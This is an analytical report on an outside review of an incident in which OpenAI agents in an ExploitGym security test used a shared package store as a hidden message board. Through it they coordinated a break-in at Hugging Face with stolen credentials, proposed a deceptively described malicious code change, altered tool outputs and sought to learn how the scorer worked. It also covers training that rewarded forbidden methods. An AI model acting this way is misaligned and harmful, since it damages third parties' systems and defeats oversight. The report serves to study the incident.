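These omissions leave the models' dispositions largely unknown. One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, though it kept using its stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering. These cases show that some agents had limits, but not how many of the 700 would have observed the same limits if breaking them had been the only way to pass.

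### From board entries to models

The investigators' evidence came in several units of observation, with very different totals.

| Unit of observation | Number | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on the board | About 1.2 million | The volume and timing of traffic | Most entries are fragments of files |
| Messages and files | Over 70,000 | What agents asked for, offered and shared | Whether a message changed what anyone did |
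| Transcripts | About 1,300 | Each agent's reasoning and actions | Agents that never found the board |
| Agents | About 1,200 on the board, of which some 700 joined the attack | How widely the behaviour spread | How much each agent contributed |
| Models | 2 | Which models were capable of this | How readily each one did it |

Agents had to cut files into pieces to fit them on the board. The investigators identified 5,855 files, which took up 1,048,169 of the 1,200,597 entries:

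1,048,169 ÷ 1,200,597 ≈ 87%

1,048,169 ÷ 5,855 ≈ 179

The average file therefore produced 179 entries. Files account for 87% of the entries but only about 8% of the combined number of messages and files, so a reviewer who counted entries would think that the agents mainly exchanged files. The number of messages also depends on the source. When the investigators rebuilt the messages from the transcripts, they counted about 110,000, partly because the transcripts include messages that agents tried and failed to post.

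The investigators needed transcripts to understand the messages on the board. A message might consist of a few abbreviations and a task number, which meant little without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. The investigators could also tell from a transcript whether the recipient acted on a message or ignored it.

Most of the transcripts came from a search for runs that had used the board, so they can't show why these agents found it when most of the tens of thousands of agents did not. Explaining that requires comparing them with agents that did not use the board, and only OpenAI had those agents' records.

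The rate of participation depends on which agents a reviewer includes. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack (700 of 1,200), but some of the others couldn't have joined because they had finished before it began. Of the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. This second rate is the better measure of how readily agents joined once they were part of the group.

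Counting agents equally also hides how much more influence some had than others. While it was active, one agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it, sometimes through intermediaries.

The search found 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither report gives the number of agents OpenAI launched with each model, so readers can't tell which model's agents were more likely to join the board.

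### Why no single run explains the attack

A reviewer who read only the run in which an agent first executed commands on Hugging Face's servers would see the break-in but miss how it started. Two days earlier, an agent in another run had asked the board for credentials to open one restricted dataset. The day after that request, an agent in a third run found some. Each step made the next one easier, and none of the three agents planned the whole attack.

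Some runs make sense only when read alongside others. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to finish early so that they could learn how the scorer worked. It worried about losing its own chance of passing, then decided, "Sacrifice rational." This decision is easier to understand as an experiment for the group, especially as the agent thought it had already spoiled its chances. To a reviewer who assumes that each agent wanted only to pass its own task, it looks like a mistake.

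Three features of the test made this possible:

- **Impossible tasks.** Agents that couldn't succeed in the permitted way looked for other ways.
- **A shared package store.** Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate could find one another.
- **Thousands of parallel runs.** Some lasted for days, so agents could hand work on and specialise.

OpenAI's figures support the importance of impossible tasks. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The other 700 tasks made up 7%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

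(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

However, a task that no model has solved may be difficult rather than impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible in the intended way, but OpenAI's models left only 22% unsolved. If both figures are right, the models must have obtained some correct flags by other routes.

OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the board. They may have had more time to find it, or more chances to exhaust the permitted options. Neither finding shows that removing one feature would have prevented the attack. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, so they might still have made contact without the package store.

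Because of the design effect, the 700 linked agents count as something much closer to one case than to 700. Another set of runs, with no message board, could have ended very differently.

### Checking whether the records were complete

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This search was more likely to find agents that broke into servers than agents that coordinated or helped them. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it.

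Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. Fifteen is a small sample, so the share needs a margin of error. One suitable formula is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.2), n is the number of messages (15), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.328 ± 0.240) ÷ 1.256, or about 7% to 45%. Even at the upper limit, the transcripts covered less than half of the messages about the attack.

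This calculation accounts for chance in sampling, but not for mistakes in the search. OpenAI searched more thoroughly for the same 15 messages and found six of them. It then sampled 2,000 messages, picked out around 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, allowing for matches the search had missed.

| Transcripts | Search | Result | 95% interval |
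|---|---|---|---|
| First 285 | Writer, by the investigators | 3 of 15 | 7% to 45% |
| First 285 | Writer, by OpenAI | 6 of 15 | 20% to 64% |
| First 285 | Writer, by OpenAI in a larger sample | 25% of about 300 | 20% to 30% |
| Final 1,300 | Writer, by the investigators | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| Final 1,300 | Exact action, by the investigators | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

For the final set, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run that had used the main board between 7 and 13 July. The investigators then traced another 100 messages, this time on any subject. For 93 of them, they found the action that wrote the message, and for six more they found only the likely writer. They concluded that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, a slightly stronger claim than this sample alone supports.

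The transcripts contain less of that activity (a bit over 90%) because many are incomplete. Some end too early, and others lost a section when the system restarted the agent's environment. The investigators used a separate method to estimate that restarts removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the result from the messages.

The check covers only what agents wrote on the main board. An agent that read the messages without replying could be missing from the transcripts and would not appear in a sample of messages. The investigators found no reason to doubt OpenAI's estimate that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package store, but they did not check it carefully.

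### How the account changed

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up making three visits.

| Visit | Records | State of the account |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries, then about 285 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts | A clearer view of the agents' ethical reasoning, but doubt about how sophisticated their coordination was |
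| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A chronology of the joint projects, with the writers and readers of most important messages |

On 3 August, between the first two visits, the investigators proposed a wider set of records. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set, saying that reconstructing the rest would take much longer. It offered more records after the tracing test showed how much was missing. The test therefore quantified the uncertainty and also led to the records that resolved much of it.

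The larger set also let the investigators correct a mistake about units. They had first taken a word that kept recurring on the board for a phase of a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that gave out so many assignments. Until then, they had also been unsure whether each name on the board referred to one agent throughout, so they could not have safely said who led the group.

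The agents had altered tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler alterations.

### Time, access and AI analysts

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for the actions in between. To estimate those, the investigators found moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that displayed the date, and spaced the other actions evenly between them. To test this method, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours.

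These tests came mostly from stretches with many known times, so the errors elsewhere are probably larger. As a further check, OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions. In ten cases the agent had seen the time, and the reconstructed times were correct to within seconds. The other ten were estimates, correct to within a few minutes. This is accurate enough to tell on which afternoon agents joined the attack, but not which of two agents had an idea first if they were only a minute apart, unless one had read the other's message.

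The investigators could not run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could run the most direct test of a cause, which would be to restore an agent's situation on 11 July, remove the message board or the impossible task, and see whether the agent still attacked. OpenAI kept copies of the model in restricted storage, so such tests may be possible later.

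Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made several errors that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

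Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the behaviour, wrote that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious. Because the same model produced both readings, the second gave the investigators little protection against a shared bias.

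Other Sol agents had joined the attack, which was a further reason for concern. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

Some findings depend on Sol's judgement more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents comes mainly from a text search of the transcripts, which anyone with the files could repeat. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from Sol's reading of each run. The investigators spot-checked Sol's work but do not report an error rate for this classification. The percentages for motive are weaker still, because the investigators had no time to inspect those labels carefully. A person could check much of Sol's labelling by reading a random sample of, say, 50 runs without seeing the labels.

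The two reports also disagree on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. Greenblatt and the METR researchers say two, while OpenAI says 14. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

### Warnings before July

OpenAI's report covers much more of the history, and the earlier events point to different causes:

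- On 12 May, an agent in training left a note in the package store asking for a missing file. Others soon began to answer such notes.
- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
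- On 4 July, the agents' activity put the store out of service. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it.
- On 7 July, after replacing the store and closing some of the gaps, OpenAI resumed its security tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from this that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. A reviewer who starts on 27 June instead of 7 July also has to ask why the test continued. OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the importance of the message board. It doesn't explain the on-call team's advice, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. Of the units of analysis, the organisation therefore has the least complete public review.

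The May events also affected the model. OpenAI states that the internal research model trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. When OpenAI later reviewed one training run that contributed to the model, it found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Unauthorised communication did not become more common overall, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Some tasks rewarded agents that had succeeded by using forbidden methods.

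This is good evidence that training strengthened the behaviour, though OpenAI does not report retraining the model without those tasks. The evidence also connects two units of analysis that reviewers might otherwise treat as alternatives. If OpenAI had closed the board in May, it would have removed a channel and stopped rewarding its models for using it.

OpenAI also tested a possible remedy, which was to give a model the software and system prompt from one of OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, this reduced the model's tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym tasks by a factor of more than 100. Because the software and prompt were added together, the result can't show which of them mattered. OpenAI doesn't name the model, and it attributes the software to ChatGPT in one part of the report and to Codex, its coding agent, in another.

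### The dispute over scope

The Indian Express criticised the limits OpenAI placed on the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The agreed period in fact began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards, and the investigators saw only one earlier transcript.

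The limits on subject mattered more than the limits on dates. The on-call team gave its advice on 27 June, within the agreed period, but the investigators could not assess it because OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope.

OpenAI also controlled part of what readers could see. It could remove any information that was not already public, except the general terms of the investigation. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They had to paraphrase others, including some whose meaning they were unsure of.

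Part of their defence is that early access was worth these restrictions. They praise OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still running, and call the exercise an excellent precedent. They accepted no payment apart from the computing credits. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

The investigators disclose a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh process could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but stand by their conclusions. The admission matters because readers cannot see which decisions were affected.

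The criticism is strongest about the organisation and training, where OpenAI's account is the only detailed one and no outsider has confirmed it. OpenAI published some embarrassing facts, such as the advice to let the test continue, so it did not use the narrow scope to hide everything, but it chose which of those facts to publish. The criticism is weaker about the agents' behaviour, because the investigators checked whether their records were complete and received more when they were not.

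In September 2026, METR also agreed to review Anthropic's incidents. It does not appear to have published that review by 7 October.
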